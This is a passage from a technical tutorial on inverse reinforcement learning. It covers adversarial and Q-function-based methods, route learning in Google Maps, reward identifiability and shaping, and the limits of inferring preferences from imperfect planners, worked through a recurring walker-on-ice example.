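2. Give each trajectory a weight proportional to exp(its total reward) divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.
3. Change the reward network so that the demonstrations score higher relative to the weighted samples.
4. Train the policy on the new reward for a few iterations, and go back to step 1.

The weights correct for a policy that isn't yet fully optimised for the reward. Suppose θ = 15 and β = 1, so that the short path across the ice has an average reward of −4 and the long road −3, but the current policy still takes each route half the time. Each short trip then counts as 0.54 of a trip and each long one as 1.46, which restores the predicted 27 per cent share for the short path.

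This approach needs a robot or simulator to run the policy on, but no formula for the dynamics. It is less precise because, when the policy is far from what the reward implies, a few trajectories carry most of the weight and the gradient becomes erratic. The weights also come from the trajectory formula that makes people look risk-seeking when outcomes are uncertain.

### Training a discriminator

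Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also from 2016, trains a second network to tell the person's behaviour from the policy's. This network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and outputs the probability D that they came from the person. The policy learns by trial and error to make D as high as possible. For a given policy, the best discriminator is

D(s, a) = d_person(s, a) / [d_person(s, a) + d_policy(s, a)]

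where d is how often each visits that state and takes that action.

The walker takes the short path a quarter of the time. If the policy takes it half the time, the discriminator's output D is 0.33 for the short path and 0.6 for the long road, so the policy shifts towards the long road. Once the policy also takes the short path a quarter of the time, D is 0.5 for both routes. GAIL has then copied the walker, but the discriminator no longer contains any information about what the walker wants.

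Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that it keeps a reward:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)]

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the current policy, whose probabilities the program can look up, and g and h are neural networks. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), or f plus an entropy bonus. When the policy matches the person, D is again 0.5 everywhere, which now requires f = log π. For the walker, f is −1.39 for the short path and −0.29 for the long road. With β = 1, the difference between these two values equals the difference in Q-values.

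An f that equals log π can't be used as it stands in a new environment, because Q-values include the old dynamics. The networks g and h are there to separate the reward from the value of later states. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant under these conditions:

- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The true reward depends only on the state, and g takes only the state as input.
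- Any two states are connected by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can follow directly from some common state.

The walker's problem does not meet the first condition because falls happen by chance. Without the restriction on g, changes in h can offset changes in g (this is reward shaping).

In the experiment with the disabled ant, Fu and colleagues made g depend only on the state. The ant trained on the learned reward learned to crawl and scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with −58.8 for the policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward transferred only partly. A version of guided cost learning with a discriminator for whole trajectories scored −43.4, but it had also done badly on the healthy ant.

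The result may be hard to reproduce. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that adversarial IRL, run on the same task in an environment built from Fu and colleagues' code, did not match the published performance.

Restricting g to states also lowers performance when the body doesn't change. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, adversarial IRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. When the reward depends on the actions themselves, some outside knowledge can replace the restriction. In the study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on, which let them separate the cost of the next episode from the value of continuing. Kim and colleagues' model of pedestrians and drivers, in which lookahead varies, also builds on adversarial IRL.

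### Reading the reward off a Q-function

Any soft Q-function already implies both a policy and a reward. With β = 1, write V_Q(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)). Rearranging the soft Bellman equation then gives

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V_Q(s′)]

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use this to replace the contest between two networks with a search for a single function. They choose Q to maximise

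J(Q) = E_demonstrations[ρ(r_Q(s, a))] − (1 − γ) E_start[V_Q(s)]

The first term favours high rewards for what the person did. The second keeps down the value of the starting states, which would rise if every action looked good. The function ρ discourages extreme rewards. With finitely many states and no restriction on Q, J has a single maximum, so training avoids the instability of adversarial methods. The method can learn from recorded transitions alone.

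Garg and colleagues report that the learned rewards correlate strongly with the true ones. But rewards that were all twice too large would correlate just as strongly, and they would change predictions of how people weigh those rewards against a new tax or fee. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, also point out that the fitted Q may not satisfy the Bellman equation. If it doesn't, the formula for r_Q doesn't give the person's reward.

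Their own method, GLADIUS, fits Q to the person's choices and adds a penalty for violating the Bellman equation. To settle which of the possible rewards is meant, the observer must already know the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. The loss for one recorded transition is

−log P(a | s) + 1[a is the anchor] × {(r + γV_Q(s′) − Q(s, a))² − γ²(V_Q(s′) − ζ(s, a))²}

The first term is the usual likelihood. In the braces, r is the anchor's known reward, and ζ is a second network trained to predict the average of V_Q(s′) after each state and action. After training, the reward of any other action is Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a).

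The subtraction corrects for randomness in the recorded transitions. Suppose θ = 15, and treat a fall as a state worth −15 and a safe arrival as one worth 0. The average over crossings is −3, but each crossing gives either 0 or −15, so even the correct Q-values have a mean squared error of 36. A program that minimised only the squared error could reduce it by underestimating the penalty for a fall. Subtracting the spread around ζ removes this error of 36.

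Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem with 20 mileage levels. Running costs rose by 1 per level, and replacing an engine cost 5. The data had 100 monthly decisions for each bus. The table shows the average percentage error in the inferred rewards, weighted by how often each state and action occurred.

| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
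| Nested loops, given the dynamics and the form of the reward | 3.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| GLADIUS | 3.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Behavioural cloning | 81% | 72% | 46% |
| IQ-Learn | 114% | 113% | 119% |

Surprisingly, a neural network does better than nested loops that have the right dynamics and form of reward. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the data, which come mostly from low mileages. The anchor may also help, since GLADIUS is given the exact reward of one action, while the nested loops estimate both costs. IQ-Learn's objective doesn't use an anchor either, so its large errors partly reflect a lack of information. At mileage 10, which never occurred in one dataset, the true running cost was 10. GLADIUS estimated it as 9.4 and the nested loops as 10.1, so the assumed linear form was more useful where there were no data.

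GLADIUS handles extra variables better. Kang and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the state without labelling them as such. With 1,000 buses, the error was 1.2 per cent with two such variables, 6.1 per cent with 20 and 11.4 per cent with 100. Nested loops can't run on a problem of that size.

The June 2026 version of the paper proves that GLADIUS converges to the true Q-function as data and training time increase, if the network can represent that function. The proof also requires that the network can adjust its output independently at every state-action pair it is fitted to, which takes at least as many weights as there are pairs. The networks in the tests had two hidden layers of ten units, which is far too few weights for the larger problems, so only the simulations provide evidence that GLADIUS works on those problems.

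### Route preferences in Google Maps

A road map is an unusual case because the dynamics are certain and fast algorithms for finding the best route already exist. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* takes advantage of both. Its method, receding horizon inverse planning, treats the traveller as random for the next H road segments and as optimal after that:

1. Find the best total reward from every segment to the destination with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path search.
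2. Starting from those values, apply the soft Bellman update H times.
3. Predict H random choices, followed by the best route to the destination.
4. Compare the predicted route with the recorded one and adjust the reward.

The planner covers the whole trip, and only the randomness is limited to a short horizon, H. Setting H = 0 gives a maximum-margin method, H = 1 gives the Boltzmann rule with hard Q-values, and an unlimited H gives maximum entropy.

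Limiting H also avoids a failure of soft planning in undiscounted problems. Suppose every junction offers two onward roads, each with reward −c. There are 2ⁿ routes of n segments, each with weight e^(−cn), so the total weight of long routes shrinks only if c is above log 2, or about 0.69. If c is smaller, the model predicts travellers will wander forever. Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition and saw training become unstable when rewards came close to zero.

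The training set contained 110 million routes and the test set another 10 million, all from people using the app's navigation over two weeks. The average drive was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments. Each region of the world had its own separately trained reward. Merging segments that had only one exit and splitting the busiest junctions made training 2.7 times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. Training the global model, which has 360 million parameters, still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, spread over a large cluster.

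The headline improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is the relative increase in how often the model's top route exactly matched the traveller's, compared with a baseline that used travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent of trips, which the paper reports as a 15.9 per cent increase. The 24.1 per cent increase is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine test cities, since the researchers had no worldwide data for those. Average overlap between the predicted and actual routes, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.69 to 0.72 for driving worldwide, which means that many of the baseline's inexact routes were already close.

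Most of the gain came from using IRL with a detailed reward, and little of it from the new planner. These are the exact matches in the nine cities, with the neural-network and link-by-link rewards combined:

| Planner | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| No random steps (maximum margin) | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| One random step (hard Q-values) | 49.9% | 55.5% |
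| All steps random (maximum entropy) | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Receding horizon | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The receding horizon method's lead over the next-best method has a p-value of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers. Its speed advantage is clearer, since with H = 10 it trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. All the trips come from people using a navigation app. Some of them presumably followed its suggestions, so the inferred reward may partly reflect what the app already recommended.

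### Confidence intervals for flexible models

The walker's θ had a simple standard error because the model had one parameter and the right form. A neural network has no comparable standard error because its training is designed to smooth the estimates, which introduces bias that can be larger than the sampling error a standard formula measures.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, start by replacing the unknown reward with log π(a | s), which the observer can estimate from choices alone. With β = 1, this substitute gives the right difference in value between any two policies under the existing dynamics. For the walker it is log 0.25 = −1.39 for the short path and log 0.75 = −0.29 for the long road. Always taking the long road is therefore better by 1.10 steps, the same gap as at the maximum-likelihood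 estimate of θ = 15.5. With only four trips, the 95 per cent interval for that gap runs from about −1.2 to 3.4.

In larger problems, van der Laan and colleagues estimate the policy and the dynamics with any flexible method, then use the data to compute a correction that cancels the leading effect of errors in those estimates. They prove that the corrected estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with the smallest variance possible under their assumptions, so ordinary confidence intervals apply. The method can also give an interval for how well the person would do if they lost some of their options and chose again among the rest. An interval for the reward itself requires a further assumption, such as a known reward for one action in each state.

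The guarantee requires many independent trajectories, a known discount factor and flexible estimates that improve fast enough with more data. It also requires every action to have a minimum probability in every state, which is doubtful for actions people almost never take. The intervals cover only sampling error, so if people don't choose by the Boltzmann rule with soft values, a narrow interval can be centred on the wrong value.

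### Choosing a method

| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| The observer can list the states and knows the dynamics | Nested loops, or Hotz and Miller's method with a few repetitions if those are too slow |
| Outcomes are certain and finding the best route is cheap | Soft planning for a few steps and the best route after that |
| There are only recorded transitions, and the reward of one action is known | GLADIUS, or Adusumilli and Eckardt's estimator if the reward is a weighted sum of features |
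| A simulator is available and the goal depends only on the state reached | Adversarial IRL with a state-only reward |
| The aim is to reproduce behaviour in the same environment | Behavioural cloning, or GAIL if a simulator is available |
| A decision depends on how much better one policy is than another | van der Laan and colleagues' intervals |

Rawat and Rust note that methods learning from recorded transitions still assume that the person's beliefs match those transitions. Before relying on an approximate method, an observer can shrink the problem until the nested loops can solve it, then check that the two methods give similar rewards on this smaller problem.

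## What observed choices leave undetermined

Suppose the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the planner, and has watched someone long enough to know their policy exactly. Many different rewards would still explain that policy equally well. Dividing one action's Boltzmann probability by another's shows why, because the denominator cancels:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (1/β) log[π(a | s) / π(b | s)]

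Choices show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good either one is. If β = 1 and a walker takes the short path a quarter of the time and the long road otherwise, the short path's Q-value is lower by log 3, or about 1.10. The two Q-values could be −4.10 and −3, or 95.90 and 97.

A policy has |S| × (|A| − 1) free parameters and a reward has |S| × |A|, so one number per state is missing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that with soft Q-values the missing number is the value of the state, and that the observer can set it to anything. For every choice of values v, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

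R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The formula is the soft Bellman equation rearranged. We can't separate the reward an action brings now from the value of where it leads using choices alone. A trainee may stay in a job because they like the work or because of what it leads to.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described this freedom in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

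γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person receives the potential of each new state on arrival and pays it back on leaving. To prove that this changes no choices, suppose that the value of every next state falls from V(s′) to V(s′) − Φ(s′). The new Q-value is then

R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The Q-value of every action in s falls by the same amount, Φ(s). The largest Q-value in s therefore also falls by Φ(s), and so does the log-sum, as we supposed. For γ < 1 the Bellman equation has only one solution, so these are the new Q-values. The differences between the Q-values in each state are unchanged, so the predicted probabilities are unchanged too.

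If the problem ends, the potential must be zero in the final state, because no later step can cancel it. Otherwise the altered reward can give wrong predictions, as the walker example shows. Suppose we add 5 for reaching the first point on the long road and subtract 5 for walking on from it. The long road is still worth −1 + 5 − 1 − 5 − 1 = −3, so the walker's choices stay the same. Then a taxi rank opens at that point, and taking a taxi home has a reward of −4, the same as four steps. Under the original reward, walking on is worth −2, so with β = 1 a walker who gets that far takes the taxi 12 per cent of the time. Under the altered reward, the predicted figure is 95 per cent, because walking on is worth −7 while the taxi is still worth −4, since a passenger skips the step where the 5 is subtracted.

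Multiplying the reward by a positive number and shaping it are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy under any dynamics. In one particular MDP with an optimal planner, other changes to the reward can also leave the choices the same, so any θ from 10 upwards fitted a walker who always takes the long road.

An observer who stores the shaping term separately for each possible next state can update the dynamics without harm, but averaging the term over next states builds in the old dynamics. The simplest reward that fits any policy, log π(a | s), is an extreme case of such averaging. Rawat and Rust show that it equals the true reward shaped with Φ = V under the old dynamics. Its values for the walker's two routes therefore stay the same when the town grits the ice.

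### The scale of the reward and β

The Boltzmann rule uses only the product of β and the Q-values, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all predictions the same. Fixing the weight on a step at −1 removes that freedom but doesn't reveal β. At a single junction the observer has one observed share, a quarter, and two unknowns. Every pair that satisfies

θ = 10 + 5.49/β

fits perfectly, including θ = 15.5 with β = 1, θ = 12.7 with β = 2 and θ = 21 with β = 0.5. More trips through the same junction would only make the 5.49 more precise.

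A second junction can separate these pairs. Suppose its short path is equally icy but saves five steps instead of two. The walker should take this path 87 per cent of the time if θ = 15.5 and β = 1, and 99 per cent of the time if θ = 12.7 and β = 2. The log-odds of the short path at the two junctions are β(2 − 0.2θ) and β(5 − 0.2θ), which differ by 3β whatever θ is. Because the reward for saving the three additional steps is known, this difference gives β. This requires β to be the same at both junctions. If the walker takes more care at one than at the other, each junction has its own unknown β.

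Different discount factors, paired with different rewards, can also explain the same choices. Rust could therefore fit Zurcher's replacements almost equally well with two very different running costs by changing the discount factor. Rawat and Rust report that Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that choices can identify the discount factor if people's beliefs match the real dynamics and the reward meets certain restrictions. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that observing experts with different planning horizons reveals both the reward and the discount factor.

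### A known reward for one action

The most direct remedy is an anchor action with a known reward, as in GLADIUS. Write a_s for the anchor in state s. Combining the Boltzmann rule with the soft Bellman equation gives

V(s) = R(s, a_s) − (1/β) log π(a_s | s) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a_s) V(s′)

V is the only unknown here, so the observer has one linear equation per state and can solve for all the values. Cao and colleagues' formula then gives the reward of every other action. If the long road is the walker's anchor and is worth −3, the junction is worth −3 − log 0.75 = −2.71. The short path is then worth −2.71 + log 0.25 = −4.10, which makes θ = 15.5.

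The fit cannot reveal a wrong anchor. Suppose the long road is really worth −1 because the walker enjoys the scenery. The short path is then worth −2.10 and θ is only 5.5. An observer who assumed the long road was worth −3 still matches the walker's observed behaviour exactly, but predicts that the walker will take the short path 84 per cent of the time after gritting, when the true figure is 47 per cent.

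Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. Setting the anchor's reward to zero in every state is convenient when one of the options is to stop or do nothing, but it assumes that this option is equally pleasant in every state. van der Laan and colleagues use a milder version, in which the observer knows some policy whose average reward is zero in every state.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

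If the reward depends only on the state, it cancels when the observer compares two actions, and only the values of the next states remain:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = γ Σ_{s′} [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, b)] V(s′)

Observed choices can show that the assumption of a state-only reward is false, which they cannot do for an anchor. There are more equations than unknown values, so for many policies no state-only reward fits. For example, under such a reward two actions with the same consequences must be equally likely, so someone who always picks one of them cares about something besides the next state.

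When a state-only reward does fit, Cao and colleagues prove that it is unique up to a constant if two conditions hold. First, either every action has a certain outcome, or each state offers at least as many sufficiently different actions as there are possible next states. Second, the states form a connected chain in which neighbours can follow from a common state, as in Fu and colleagues' theorem. The second condition is not enough alone, because if each state offered only one action, chance could link all the states but the person's behaviour would carry no information about the reward.

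The chain breaks when someone alternates between day and night states. Adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time reward changes no choices, because the discounted loss each night cancels the gain from the day before. The walker's junction fails the condition on actions if falling, arriving home and being on the road are separate states, because two actions can lead to three next states. The observer could estimate θ at the junction only by assuming what the steps were worth.

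### Several environments

People often face the same wants in changed circumstances, and each change rules out some rewards. Suppose the observer knows that β = 1 but not how the walker feels about the long road. Let D be how much worse the long road is than a dry short path, which is 2 if only steps matter. The log-odds of the short path are then

D − 0.2θ on icy days, and D − 0.02θ on gritted days

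The icy days give −1.10. If the walker takes the short path 84 per cent of the time on gritted days, subtracting one equation from the other gives θ of about 15.5 and D of about 2. If the figure is 47 per cent, θ is about 5.5 and D is about 0, which matches the walker who enjoys the scenery.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an observer who sees two people with the same reward, but different dynamics or discount factors, can identify the reward up to a constant if the two problems differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to explain how they must differ. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong one. Rolland and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts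 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), give exact conditions for identification with two and three environments, and with two people who differ only in their discount factors.

Two environments that barely differ satisfy the theorem, but in practice small errors in the log-odds then cause large errors in θ. If gritting cut the risk only from 0.2 to 0.18, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the log-odds would change the estimate of θ by 5. When the risk falls to 0.02, the same error changes it by about 0.6. The theorem also assumes that β is known and that both β and the reward are the same in both environments. The reward may differ if the people observed in winter are commuters and those observed in summer are on holiday.

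A deadline can replace the second environment. Near the deadline, a person's choices mostly reflect immediate reward because little future remains, while earlier choices also reflect later rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can use this change in behaviour to identify the reward up to a constant. To do so, the observer must know what the final state is worth, the reward must not change over time, and the available actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths.

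### Choosing the environments

An observer who can alter the environment should choose changes that reveal something new. On icy days, raising D by 1 and θ by 5 leaves the walker's choices the same, so the observer can't distinguish the original values from the raised ones, however many icy trips they watch. A single trip after gritting gives some evidence about which values are right.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an algorithm. It assumes a reward that is linear in known features, a known β and a fixed list of possible environments:

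1. Request demonstrations in each environment in turn until the reward estimate is reasonably good.
2. Use the estimate to work out, for each environment, how strongly its choices depend on combinations of parameters that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.
3. Request a demonstration in the environment with the most to add, update the estimate and repeat step 2.

They prove a bound on the reward the person would lose, in the worst listed environment, if someone planned with the estimated reward instead of the true one. After the first phase, the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are listed. An unlisted environment may add a loss that no further data removes, because it depends on combinations of parameters that none of the listed environments reveal.

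The simulations used random problems with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations across ten environments, the researchers tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. In the "uniform" sets, a reward learned in one environment transferred poorly to every other. In the "mixed" sets, only some pairs of environments were similar.

| Where the demonstrations came from | Worst loss × 100, uniform set | Worst loss × 100, mixed set |
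|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Taking turns first, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment, IRL | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One environment, behavioural cloning | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Actively choosing the environments mattered only when they differed unevenly. IRL from a single environment did worse than copying the behaviour, which counts against the idea that inferred rewards transfer better than policies. In these tests, inferred rewards transferred better only when the data came from several environments.

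In another test, the observer could choose among 100 small mazes with three goals. Active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random there, which showed that no reachable square was better than any other. The version covered by the theorem, which begins by taking turns, needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. All the simulated experts followed the choice rule that the algorithm assumed, so the savings with real people could be smaller.

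### Predictions that don't need a unique reward

Some questions have the same answer under every reward that fits. Three such rewards for the walker, all with β = 1, give these predictions for how often the walker takes the short path:

| Reward | Now | With a toll on the long road worth one step | With the ice gritted |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 15.5, long road worth −3 | 25% | 48% | 84% |
| θ = 5.5, long road worth −1 | 25% | 48% | 47% |
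| log π | 25% | 48% | 25% |

The toll predictions agree because adding a known charge to a shaped reward gives a shaped version of the charged reward. Predictions about closing a route also agree, because shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, including those that remain. Shaping also changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so an observer can use log π in place of the true reward to compare policies in the existing environment. But the toll prediction does depend on β, and would be 71 per cent with β = 2 and θ = 12.7.

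Rewards that fit the observed choices equally well can predict different actions when the dynamics change, as they do with gritting. Even then, the observer may not need to identify the reward completely. According to Rawat and Rust, Rolland and colleagues prove that if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, predictions transfer to new environments without full identification. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a more general test. It works out which changes to a reward would not show up in each kind of data, and which changes each application can tolerate. The data are good enough if the application can tolerate every change that would not show up in them. Ordinary demonstrations are therefore enough for setting a toll, but not for deciding whether the walker minds falls more than another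 walker does.

### Rewards that survive imperfect demonstrators

An observer who doubts the Boltzmann rule can assume less about mistakes and accept a set of rewards as the answer. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that each demonstrator's average total reward is within a declared amount ε of the best possible. They keep every reward consistent with all these bounds.

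The walker takes the short path a quarter of the time. If θ is above 10, those trips reduce the walker's average reward by 0.25 × (0.2θ − 2). If θ is below 10, the trips on the long road reduce it by 0.75 × (2 − 0.2θ). With ε = 0.5, values of θ from 6.7 to 20 fit the walker's choices. If a second walker with the same preferences and the same ε always takes the long road, those choices rule out every value below 7.5. With ε = 0, only θ = 10 fits the first walker's choices, as with an optimal planner.

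Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator shrinks the set if they spend enough time, relative to their ε, on states and actions that nobody else has tried. They also give two conditions, either of which ensures that the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second is that for each badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's bound excludes it, which can hold even if all the demonstrators are poor.

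Their grid-world experiment, which has 20 portals, illustrates the second condition. Each of 20 simulated demonstrators knows how to use only one portal, so at any given portal 19 of them behave as if it weren't there. The researchers measured how far from optimal the best policy appeared under the inferred reward. With their method, this figure fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats what most demonstrators do as a sign of what is good.

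They found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model to score arithmetic solutions. Each demonstrator could use only one of five tools. On average the model preferred a perfect solution to a nearly perfect one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy. In both experiments the demonstrators' errors came from ignorance of particular things, a kind of error that the maximum entropy method doesn't allow for.

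The set always includes a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, unless the observer adds something to exclude it, such as the walker's fixed step cost. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline known to be worse. They also need ε, which the observer may have to guess. If ε is too small, the set can exclude the true reward. A walker with θ = 15.5 falls short by 0.27 on average, so an observer who chose ε = 0.25 would exclude the correct value.

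### When the planner is unknown too

Specifying ε means making an assumption about how well someone plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They define a planner p as any function that turns a reward R into a policy, so p includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy π, which gives exactly what the person would do in every state, and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

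Every reward R is compatible with the observed policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that whatever someone does to help, some reward makes the helper's regret at least half the worst possible regret, and the observed behaviour can't rule that reward out.

Four pairs matter most in the argument. Take a walker who always chooses the long road:

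| Planner | Reward | An assumption that would exclude the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the long road whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere | Choices depend on what people want |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking the long road, 0 for the short path | People care about outcomes such as falls, not about following a particular route |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for taking the long road, 0 for the short path | People tend to choose what they like |
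| Reverses the sign of the reward, then plans as the walker really does | The walker's real reward with its sign reversed | People tend to choose what they like |

Observing choices in more environments doesn't help. Gritting the path could separate two rewards only because the planner stayed fixed while the dynamics changed. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the predicted choice the same in every environment, because the two reversals cancel. The first planner in the table can also match the person's choices in every environment, because it can contain a complete list of what the person does in each one.

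Choosing the simplest explanation, the usual way to decide among many, does not identify the real pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. A program that produces a fitting pair needs only a few more lines of code to produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines are also enough to build each of the first three pairs in the table from the policy, so these pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The program for the last pair needs only two more minus signs than the program for the real one.

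The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the real pair could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as picking the largest of several numbers, take little code. That assumption seems fair.

They also conjecture that the real pair is much more complex than the first three. It would have to specify exactly how large each human bias is, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake across cultures, and one person's answer can change with the wording of the question, so behaviour alone may not determine the answer. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. The case against using simplicity to choose a pair doesn't depend on it, because a tie in simplicity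 between the real pair and the reversed one is enough to prevent the observer from telling whether the walker hates falls or loves them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we also need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. We can't get these from observation, because every pair predicts the same observations. Ordinary IRL makes such assumptions whenever it uses a positive β and a list of outcome features. Armstrong and Mindermann object that assuming people are rational apart from random noise is too strong, since many human errors are systematic. They hope that weaker assumptions will be enough.

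### Replies to the argument

Several proposals try to repair the measure of simplicity. One counts running time as well as program length, since a planner that tests every action against a stored policy is slow. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the planner that ignores the reward takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Another limits the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, but the first pair in the table has the simplest possible reward and the second has one of the simplest planners. A third requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the first three pairs, but an opponent could balance the complexity by using one of them in half of the states and another in the other half. None of these proposals excludes the pair with both signs reversed, whose planner and reward are each almost exactly as complex and as fast as the real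 ones.

Another reply is that people infer what others want all the time and often agree in their conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and treat it as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. The agreement makes those assumptions easier to find, perhaps by asking people to judge examples, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are correct.

One could also try to derive the planner from evolution or from limited computing power, by treating apparent biases as the best use of a brain with few resources. This would restrict the planner without requiring a list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely difficult in practice and assumes that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they do not.

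The most promising reply may be to look at how a person decides as well as what they decide. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want Bob's money, or she may want Bob to win and feel flattered. If she wants the money, her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants Bob to win, the procedure estimates her chance from Bob's confident manner and calls if that chance is below a half. Both procedures call on this hand, but their code differs. Evidence about the code goes beyond the policy, so the theorem doesn't rule out using it. Someone would still have to establish that a variable in the code, or a pattern in a brain, represents the chance of winning.

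In practice, researchers restrict the planner to a small family, or try to learn it from tasks where they already know the reward. If the family is right, little more may be needed, as the walker example shows. Suppose β can be negative, so that the walker may favour worse routes. At the first junction, β = −1 with θ = 4.5 fits as well as β = 1 with θ = 15.5. At the second junction, where the short path saves five steps, the first pair predicts that the walker takes it 2 per cent of the time and the second predicts 87 per cent, so a few trips would show which pair fits better. But this works only because the observer fixed the weight on a step at −1, and so assumed that walkers dislike extra steps. Without that assumption, the observer could not distinguish, at any junction, a walker who dislikes steps and falls and favours better routes from one who enjoys both and favours worse routes.

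## When the person has wrong beliefs about the dynamics

People choose according to what they expect to happen, so the planner needs the dynamics the person believes in. These internal dynamics can differ from the real ones. If η stands for their parameters, the Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = Σ_{s′} T_η(s′ | s, a) [R_θ(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The reward is inside the sum because it depends on outcomes, such as falls, that the person also has to predict. The real dynamics still determine where the person ends up, but they don't affect the choice.

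Suppose the walker thinks the chance of a fall on the ice is 0.4, when it is really 0.2. With β = 1, the four recorded trips fit best when the believed chance times θ is 3.1. An observer who uses the walker's belief gets θ = 7.7, and one who uses the real chance gets θ = 15.5. Choices at this junction determine only this product, so more trips wouldn't show which observer is right.

The two estimates lead to opposite advice. If θ is 7.7, the short path is really worth −2.55 and the long road −3, so the walker should cross the ice more often and would gain from learning the true risk. If θ is 15.5, the long road is better by 1.1.

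News about the ice can separate the two accounts, depending on what the walker hears:

| Account | P(short) now | After learning that gritting has cut the chance to 0.05 | After learning only that gritting removes three-quarters of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.2, θ = 15.5 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Believes 0.4, θ = 7.7 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

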